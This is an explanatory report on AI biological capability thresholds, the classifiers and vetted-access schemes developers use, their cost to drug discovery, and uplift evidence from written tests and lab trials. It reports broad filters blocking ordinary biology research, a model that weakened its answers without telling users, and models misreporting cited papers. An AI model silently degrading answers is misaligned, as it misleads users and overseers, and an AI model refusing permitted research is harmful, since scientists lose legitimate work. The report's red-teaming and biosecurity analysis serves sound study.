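# Biological capability thresholds and AI drug discovery: do limits on dangerous biology cost less than limits on cyber or AI research?

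## Why biological limits are thought to cost less than other AI limits

A biological capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability in work relevant to biological weapons at which a developer or government calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noted in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that every safety framework from a leading AI developer referred to biological risk in some way. Developers also set thresholds for cyberattacks and for AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

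If countries agreed to limit AI only where it threatens catastrophe, how much profitable AI would the limits cover? Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed limits of this kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He argued that outside testers should examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government could block a model's release only on those grounds. Amodei also wants countries to coordinate their rules, partly because compatible standards would burden companies less.

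Some of the dangers on that list overlap with ordinary business more than others. Software companies pay people to look for flaws in code, while nobody can lawfully sell a biological weapon. This difference is the basis for the claim that biological thresholds restrict less work of commercial value than thresholds for cyberattack or AI research. Drug discovery is the main test of that claim, because the industry is large and needs much of the same biology that a weapon-maker would. Amodei thinks AI's biggest humanitarian benefits will probably come from biomedicine.

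### General models, design tools and safeguards

A general model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, learns from broad data and can answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields. It learns biology from the scientific papers and textbooks in its training data. A biological design tool is a specialised model that learns from biological or chemical data and predicts or designs molecules, proteins or genomes. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, gives two examples in *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*: AlphaFold 3, which predicts how biological molecules fit together, and Evo 2, which models DNA sequences at the scale of whole genomes. A scientist might ask a general model to summarise what researchers know about a disease, then use a design tool to predict a protein's shape from its sequence.

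Thresholds for general models are based on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system over what they could do with other available resources. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find provides no uplift, even if the text looks alarming, so Anthropic compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. Developers worry about two kinds of user in particular. A novice threshold concerns models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. An expert threshold concerns models that can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new one.

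Biology is hard to police because so much of it is dual-use. The same work can serve medicine or harm, and the request alone often does not show which. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples: scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the materials and technology for weapons often overlap with those for ordinary research.

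Developers have two main ways to enforce a limit once a model reaches a threshold. One is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. The other is vetted access, which restricts certain abilities to people or organisations that have passed checks on their identity, purpose and security. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes combining the two. The system would sort the model's output into categories, then check whether the user has the credentials for that category. Without such a check, a developer that cannot tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker will refuse too much, too little, or both. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, takes a similar approach. Its test sorts questions into those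 a model should always answer, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and those it should refuse.

A threshold may cover only help with a weapon of mass casualties, while the classifier that a developer builds in response may block far more, and this difference matters for any estimate of cost. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests, including many that were almost certainly harmless, so that it could offer the model for other uses without waiting for a more precise filter. It narrowed the filter in August, but its current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, advises against using Fable for professional biology research and drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and drug design often go to a less capable model.

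### From target to approved drug

Drug development begins with a target, usually a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Researchers gather evidence that changing this activity would help patients, then search for compounds that have any effect on the target. Chemists modify the best of these over many rounds, making them more potent, better at reaching the right tissue and less harmful elsewhere, until one is good enough to become a drug candidate.

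Researchers next run laboratory and animal tests to look for toxic effects and help choose a safe first dose for people. Human trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the drug. Amodei estimates that a candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline.

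The Belfer Center points out that a promising molecule from an AI system still has to go through animal tests and human trials, and that its value remains uncertain until it does. The drug industry still has strong reasons to want help. Between 1950 and 2012, the number of approved drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years.

The Belfer Center expects AI to save time and money mainly in the early stages of drug development. A biological limit is also most likely to interfere at those stages. A chemist who wants to make a compound less toxic has to ask what makes it toxic, and a strict filter on a general model may flag that question as dangerous. Later stages involve a lot of statistics, patient recruitment and regulatory writing, which are less likely to trigger a biology filter. So a limit could block the uses of AI that a drug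 company's chemists most want, even if it left much of the company's other AI use unaffected.

### Three meanings of commercial overlap

Commercial overlap is the share of a model's commercially valuable use that a given threshold or safeguard would restrict. This can differ from the share of requests restricted. Suppose a filter stops 1% of a model's requests, but those requests come from work that brings in 5% of the developer's revenue. The commercial overlap is then 5%. How much of that 5% the developer loses depends on what the customers do next.

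People who discuss the cost of a limit may have any of three losses in mind, and these can come apart.

The narrowest kind of cost is the revenue AI developers lose. A blocked request doesn't always lose the developer a sale. When Fable hands a biology question to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models, for example, the customer still pays for the answer. The developer loses money if customers use the service less, switch to a cheaper model or leave. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a discussion of refusal policy from the AI security company Irregular, warns that excessive restrictions drive away valuable customers.

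Drug companies and laboratories can lose value even when the developer loses little. Their loss is the difference between the research they could have done with the restricted model and the research they can do with the alternatives. *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a researcher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how one model declined to help with vaccine work and another, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, helped substantially more. The first developer lost some use of its product, but the researcher could continue the work. If an agreement bound every developer, no competitor could win the customer, so each developer would have less to fear from imposing the limit, but the researcher would have no other developer to turn to.

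Society can also lose health benefits when treatments arrive late or never. The accounts of the AI developer and the drug company don't fully record this loss, because patients often gain more from a medicine than its maker earns. The loss would also take years to appear, since a compound found this year would not reach patients until well into the 2030s, given the length of trials and review. Anthropic considers biology and medicine AI's greatest opportunity to do good, yet it was willing to release its model with almost all biology blocked. These positions are consistent if the revenue at stake is small and the eventual benefit to patients is large. Anyone who says the losses from biological limits are small therefore needs to specify whether they mean losses to developers, drug companies or patients.

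### The four premises of the contrast claim

Nobody appears to have set out the contrast claim in full. The closest published statement comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (2024) that a developer could keep biology out of its main model and offer it separately, but could not do this with hacking ability. Greenblatt's concern was how to prevent misuse, and a commercial argument needs further steps. The following four premises are a reconstruction, drawn from partial statements by developers, security specialists and researchers:

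1. Few paying customers need the abilities that the biological thresholds describe.
2. The customers who need similar biology are few enough to vet.
3. Drug discovery relies on specialised tools, which thresholds on general models leave alone.
4. Cyberattack and AI research offer no such separation from ordinary paid work.

The first three premises back one another up. If many customers need sensitive biology, vetting could still restore their access. If vetting is slow, drug companies could still use their specialised tools. But without the fourth premise, these three can't show that biological limits cost less than other limits. Even if biological limits cost very little, the claim would fail if limits on cyberattack or AI research cost equally little.

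Developers' descriptions of their own safeguards support the idea that few customers need the restricted abilities. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that its classifiers blocked a "narrow class" of potentially harmful information. On this view, the thresholds describe help with weapons, for which there is no lawful demand, and a well-made filter can block that help without hindering medicine. Others doubt that dangerous knowledge can be separated so neatly from medical knowledge. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Anthropic itself also wrote later, in its account of Fable, that beneficial and harmful uses are often difficult to tell apart.

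The case for vetting is that professional drug research takes place in organisations whose identity and reputation can be checked. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, restricts its life sciences model to qualified customers, and *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among those it works with. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate scheme for OpenAI's mainline models, in which applicants must give details of their organisation and intended use. Anthropic runs a verification programme for life scientists. But a list of large companies leaves out students, small laboratories and newcomers to the field, and a verification programme takes time to build. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic said that biologists and chemists would for now remain limited to its Opus-class models while it enrolled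 the programme's first participants and worked with the US government on access to stronger models.

Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 specialised AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. A threshold that applies only to general models would not affect a company that designs its molecules with one of these tools. However, Chan and colleagues also describe systems in which a general model plans the research and operates the specialised tools, so restricting the model may hinder use of the tools. Some biosecurity specialists also want controls on the tools themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the security organisation NTI, recommends that developers match access to the risk each tool poses. If governments took up that advice, the limit would also cover the most sensitive tools.

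The remaining premise is that dangerous work in other fields closely resembles normal work. Irregular argues that this is true of cybersecurity because defenders and attackers both scan networks, debug programs and analyse code, often with the same software. AI research poses a similar difficulty because much of it is programming and running experiments, and customers in many industries also pay to use models for those tasks.

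Anthropic's practice gives some support to critics of the premise. Its page on Claude Mythos 5.2 describes one verification programme for cybersecurity customers and another for biologists. The company has also tried to keep its limits on AI research narrow. The current restrictions on Fable cover what Anthropic calls a narrow set of tasks in the development of frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure that trains a model across many machines. When the company first introduced limits on AI development work, it estimated that they would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, as Fortune (2026) reported. The limits still provoked a backlash, in large part because the model would weaken its answers without telling the user. The estimate also doesn't measure how much the affected customers were paying or how much the blocked work was worth to them.

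## How the biological thresholds are defined and judged

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, took effect in July 2026 and contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

A model crosses the novice threshold, which Anthropic calls CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a known type of weapon and deploy it. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic background. The weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

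A model crosses the expert threshold, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but could use the model instead and get all the way from designing a weapon to deploying it. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities, and the "small number" of specialists means something like hundreds. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

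For the novice threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers, exemptions for trusted users and rewards for reporting weaknesses in the classifiers. For the expert threshold, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover "an expanded set of potential use cases". If a model crossed the expert threshold, the classifiers would therefore cover more of biology, and drug companies would be among the first to notice the change.

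OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Preparedness Framework*, has levels called High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. For example, when GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, OpenAI had to monitor and restrict its own staff's use of the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The framework dates from 2025, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of its approach.

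### Whose ability, compared with what, for how much harm

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, collects the wording its members used for their thresholds in May 2025. The entries below for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from the brief. DeepMind's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together.

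| Threshold | Whose ability | Compared with | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, novice | People with a basic technical background | No stated baseline | A known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, expert | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | A new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19, or more |
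| OpenAI, High | People with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | A known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model itself working through connected equipment | No stated baseline | A highly dangerous new threat or, if the model works alone, any new or regulated one |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | A person or group with few resources | No stated baseline | A mass casualty event |

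Developers agree most about thresholds for novices. According to the Frontier Model Forum, nearly every published framework asks some version of whether the model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. The Forum found no such consensus about skilled users. Only some developers had thresholds for them, and the levels varied. Microsoft's Medium level starts when a model gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat, far below Anthropic's requirement that the model replace a world-leading specialist.

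Nobody has settled how much help is "significant". The Forum accepts that developers have to use their own judgement, which makes it hard to compare one company's decision with another's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, points out that the High level for biology and chemistry could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices or one that enables all of them.

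The choice of baseline also affects how much useful work a threshold restricts. If developers compare a new model with whatever is freely available today, the threshold rises each time a rival releases something stronger. A series of small steps could then add up to a dangerous ability without any one model crossing the threshold. The Forum gives this as a reason to use a fixed year, although it warns that a fixed year may become too inflexible as the world changes. With a 2021 or 2023 baseline, a model can stay above the threshold after many other models have gained the same abilities. Restricting it would then still limit its users' work, while an attacker could turn to another model.

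Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to mentioning ordinary science, because it covers significant help with "dual-use scientific protocols". The help must also substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, so the threshold doesn't cover every laboratory protocol. But a developer would still have to find and restrict ordinary laboratory skill.

### Three kinds of ordinary work

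Suppose a biology student asks a chatbot how viruses get into cells. A textbook would answer the question just as well, so the model provides no uplift and neither threshold is relevant. Fable's original filter might well have blocked the question anyway, but only because the filter was so broad.

A vaccine laboratory comes closer to the novice threshold when one of its scientists asks the model why an experiment keeps failing. The Frontier Model Forum lists troubleshooting among the kinds of help that can reduce the expertise a low-skilled attacker needs, so a model that does this well has part of the ability that the threshold describes. However, the laboratory's staff have years of training and could probably find the fault themselves, so the model mostly saves them time, while a novice gains an ability they didn't have. Vetting could also distinguish the laboratory from the novice, at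 least if the laboratory is established.

A drug company that wants to design a protein nobody has made before has no published protocol to follow. It needs people who can propose designs, decide which are worth testing and interpret the results. Such people are scarce and expensive, and the company would pay for a model that could replace some of them. That model would be close to Anthropic's definition of the expert threshold, with a medicine in place of the weapon. Most of the stages that Anthropic lists, including design, verification and validation, and formulation, are also normal steps in making a drug.

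Some of Anthropic's tests for the expert threshold come from the biotechnology industry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with those models, describes two tests that Anthropic ran with the company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model designs RNA sequences, and Anthropic compares its results with those of 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. The other involves a harmless virus that gene therapies often use to deliver DNA. Anthropic treats a high score as an early indicator of danger because designing new sequences is an early step in many ways of making a weapon, though the same is true of many ways of developing a medicine.

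The similarity is limited because the expert threshold covers the entire path from design to deployment, and no drug company needs to spread a disease. A model could be superb at designing proteins and still fall well short of the threshold. But a model that could manage the whole path would almost have to be good at the parts that drug companies want. Since a classifier works on individual requests, it can interrupt the path only by blocking some of those parts.

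The novice threshold has less in common with drug research than the expert threshold does, because it concerns known weapons and people without much training, while drug companies look for new molecules and employ specialists. A developer can describe a known weapon in advance and train a filter to recognise requests about it, but a filter against weapons that don't exist yet has to cover more general research skills. The claim that few paying customers need the restricted abilities is therefore much more plausible for the novice threshold.

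### How developers reach a decision

No single test can settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to weigh several kinds of evidence, but says it's still unclear which combination is enough. Anthropic uses automated tests, trials that measure how much a model helps people, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic runs many of these on a version of the model without the usual safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs.

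In its decision on Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the novice threshold, though it admitted that it was hard to be fully confident of this. It judged that the model hadn't crossed the expert threshold.

Anthropic couldn't answer the second question with automated tests alone. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's marks for notable capability on most of them, but Anthropic considers these tests necessary but not sufficient, so it relied heavily on people's opinions. Experts rated how much the model added on a scale from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

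Anthropic also identified four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. The model rarely came up with new ideas. It tended to build on whatever plan the user gave it, even a poor one. It sometimes misreported the findings of papers it cited, and its laboratory plans could include confident guesses or ignore practical limits, such as the number of staff. A team that relied on the model would still need a specialist to check its work, because anyone who didn't already know the field would miss many of these errors.

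In one exercise, by contrast, five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were not. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had an expert, and the best of the other teams beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the other three biologists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That is a form of substitution for specialists, although the task was defensive and all three had PhDs.

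Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the expert threshold, but they thought the decision depended too much on a few people. For example, only three experts assessed the model's help with chemistry. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and the third gave it 0. The reviewers also suspected that one of the automated tests understated the model's ability, because by their estimate the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. They wanted an independent body to check the findings on weapons, as the evaluation organisation METR had done for the model's ability in AI research.

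A drug company would want Anthropic to fix all four weaknesses, because a model with original ideas and sound scientific judgement would be far more useful in research. Each fix would also bring the model closer to the expert threshold. If this reasoning is right, the threshold will overlap more with pharmaceutical work as models improve, even if its wording stays the same.

### A change of wording

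Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold for new weapons in version 3.3 of its policy, in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic called the change a clarification and not a substantive revision, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of company policy changes.

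The difference soon mattered for Mythos 5. When Anthropic released the model, it wrote that Mythos 5 fell short of the expert threshold but that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which seems very likely to meet the threshold as it was worded earlier. According to The Next Web, Anthropic took the same position in its August 2026 Risk Report, a regular assessment of all its models. It said the models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold.

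The current threshold is broader in one respect, because it starts at damage comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February described the threat from new weapons as damage far beyond that level.

The AI commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new definition leaves out every way of helping an attacker except replacing an expert. He also thinks developers should honour their thresholds even if they later decide that crossing one was harmless, because a commitment has little value if the company can revise it under pressure to release a model. He expects Anthropic and its rivals instead to move a threshold when a model crosses it harmlessly, and to restrict a model that looks dangerous even if it hasn't crossed one.

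This flexibility also makes it harder for a drug company to predict from the text of a threshold which abilities it will lose.

### The ratings so far

The novice threshold or its equivalent no longer affects only a developer's most advanced product. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three versions of the model High for biological and chemical risk, including Luna, the cheapest, which is meant for everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* gave the new versions of Sol and Luna the same rating. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having crossed the novice threshold but not the expert one. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

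Anthropic's Risk Reports also rate the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risks from both known and new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the new ones, according to a news report on Webull. In February, it had given new weapons the same rating but rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". It later decided that the February rating for known weapons should have been low as well, because its safeguards had been weaker than it thought, although its models were no more capable. For about eleven months, its biological filters hadn't covered conversations on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, The Next Web reports. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse.

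### Restrictions before a threshold is crossed

Developers often apply safeguards without having established that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company couldn't rule out that the model had crossed one, so it released the model with stronger protections. The system cards for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* and *GPT-5* report that the company had no "definitive evidence" that either model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated both as High as a precaution.

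Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 the same official status as Opus 5, above the novice threshold and below the expert one, but applies wider biological safeguards to it, which restrict dual-use research. Fable 5.1, the version of the same model for general use, kept the biological safeguards of Fable 5. Scientists lost access to some research abilities because the model had come near the expert threshold, although Anthropic had concluded that it hadn't crossed it.

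*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* considers what determines when restrictions begin, if the official thresholds don't. The post proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces the particular obstacles that an attacker faces. Companies that depend on AI for research would then have some notice of coming restrictions, but developers would also have more points at which to restrict biology.

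The developers' main reason for acting early is that they can't measure the danger precisely. Anthropic says that its time-limited tests may miss risks that come from a general improvement in research ability, and that even experienced scientists struggle to get the most out of a model. A tester may have missed an ability that a more persistent attacker would find later. If developers waited for proof that a model had crossed a threshold, someone might already have used it to do harm.

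Anthropic also argues that sophisticated actors can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This concern applies mainly to the expert threshold, since a state programme has little need of help meant for novices. Well-funded attackers are also harder to detect through vetting, because they are more likely than novices to have a laboratory and a plausible reason for asking.

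Finally, the possible harm is so large that even a small chance of it may justify a costly precaution. Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, estimated that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Its estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from new weapons ranged from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Thezvi thought even 1 in 50 was too low, and that a risk of that size would already be more than enough to make the problem a priority.

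These reasons support early restrictions on both kinds of help, but a mistake about the expert threshold would do more harm to drug research. If a developer wrongly decides that a model has crossed the novice threshold, a precise filter will mostly withhold instructions for known weapons, which drug companies don't need. Restrictions wrongly imposed at the expert threshold would withhold research skills that these companies do need, possibly for years, because no test yet exists that would prove the developer wrong.

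## How much general chatbots help with biology

How much a general model helps a biologist depends on three abilities. The simplest is recalling facts, such as what researchers already know about a protein. Another is troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed and what to change. The hardest is carrying a project from an idea to a finished result.

Textbook facts provide little uplift, but help with troubleshooting is harder to find elsewhere. Troubleshooting often relies on tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up through practice and rarely write down, and novices have none of it. The novice threshold covers troubleshooting and carrying a project through. The expert threshold also covers original ideas and scientific judgement.

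Paying customers want much the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), which presents a test modelled on real research, describes scientists designing difficult experiments, troubleshooting, reconciling conflicting results and deciding what to do next. It notes that their work seldom comes down to recalling one fact. A company with hundreds of biologists has little reason to pay much for facts they could look up.

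### Scores on written tests

The best-known test of troubleshooting is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the biology tests developers use, says the questions concern practical problems in complex laboratory work, often include images and often rely on tacit knowledge. The test's makers tried to write questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

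OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in early 2025. It beat 94% of the virologists on questions from their own fields (METR, 2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for the model OpenAI released in November 2026. That score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures what the model can do rather than what an ordinary user would get from it.

Progress has recently been slower and less even. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test, and it did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no sudden jump in ability. But the leading models were already well ahead of the experts on these tests, so they would still be well ahead even after a long pause.

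A high test score doesn't prove that a model is useful in a laboratory. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares AI safety tests to laboratory experiments, which can produce a valid result that doesn't support the broader claim people want to make. For example, a model may be able to find errors that a tester has inserted into published laboratory instructions, but that isn't direct evidence that it could help someone whose own experiment has failed. A novice would have to notice the problem and describe it clearly before the model could help, whereas in a written test an expert has already done both.

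### Trials with people at a computer

Uplift trials measure something closer to what the thresholds describe, because they compare people who have a model with people who don't. RAND, an American research institute, published an early trial in 2024. Thirty-six people worked in small teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The teams used public versions of the chatbots, which refused some requests, so safeguards may partly explain the result.

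OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 in the same year, with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. The trial used a research version of the model that refused less. Both groups did slightly better with the model, but again the differences weren't significant. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the experts gained 0.88 points and the students gained 0.25.

The results looked different by 2025. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic attributes the change since the 2023 experiment, which found no difference, to better models.

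Anthropic's later trials tested people with more training. PhD-level biologists who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with the model earned 64% of the available marks on average, against 37% for the comparison group. None of their plans was fully workable. All of these trials ended with a written plan, so they didn't test whether participants could carry it out.

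Novices can gain even more on computer-based biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices long sessions with several models on eight sets of biology problems. These novices were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, the models did better on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer.

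### Trials in the laboratory

The first laboratory trials were too small to support firm conclusions. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and saw no uplift, although everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. A pilot with ten participants at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, also produced no significant result.

The research organisation Active Site then ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the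 internet. Everyone worked alone, without a teacher, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks used harmless materials but required skills that also matter in making a virus. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four participants with a model (5.2%) and five without one (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

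The models seemed to help with parts of the work. The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the model group completed one basic task, against 62.5% of the internet group, a significant difference. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate stages, and for 21 of them, more people in the model group reached the stage than in the internet group.

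Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks to estimate the effect on a typical task. Their best estimate was that a model makes success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Because so few people had finished, the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than their planned comparison.

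Because completion rates were low, the trial could also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is better evidence against the very large effects that some people feared. Before the results came out, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records expected 27% of the model group to finish, compared with 12% of the internet group. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the outcome.

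### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the two novice trials of 2026. One found a roughly fourfold gain on computer-based tasks, and the other found a small and uncertain gain in lab work. Both results can be right, because users may not know how to ask about a problem that the model could solve.

Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists benefit more from a model because they can spot a wrong answer and ask a precise follow-up question. The novices in their study often couldn't do this. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. Four in ten people in the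 model group never uploaded an image to a model.

Bad advice was also part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks. One task began with a choice that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis implied that 56 members of the model group had chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a choice that could have worked, and 12 of them completed the task. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% suggested by the original count. Nobody can know how many of the others would have succeeded with better advice, but poor manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to.

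More accurate models in late 2026 could help a lot if earlier models were misleading participants, but greater knowledge would make little difference if the main obstacle was poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they cope better with badly written questions. They therefore think that a new trial could find greater uplift. That is still a prediction, because novices may fail to use better answers correctly.

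Recent evidence also suggests that models have improved less at long tasks than at answering questions. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found that models were getting better at biology questions but still struggled to complete one design task from start to finish.

Laboratory trials will probably keep lagging behind the models. METR notes that four leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and that a team of four spent more than a year on it. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some of the major written tests, so METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. It proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide.

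Trials can also understate or overstate what an attacker could eventually do with a model's help. They could understate it because participants may be slow to learn how to use the model well, and other companies may later build tools that make it more helpful. Active Site's trial could overstate it because Active Site gave participants a working laboratory, a stock of materials and hourly pay, and divided the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, then put all the steps together.

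### The dispute over what holds novices back

People who worry most about novices think missing knowledge has been the main barrier, and that AI is removing it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that tacit knowledge is a label for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to run a full procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but think the simplest routes to serious harm don't require it.

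As evidence, they point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that school pupils and amateurs also learn laboratory work. This shows that the skills are common, but it's weaker evidence about someone working alone, since most of those students had teachers and a well-run laboratory. Active Site's results fit both sides. Novices did better than the researchers expected at one basic skill that people usually learn from a mentor, yet hardly anyone completed the core tasks.

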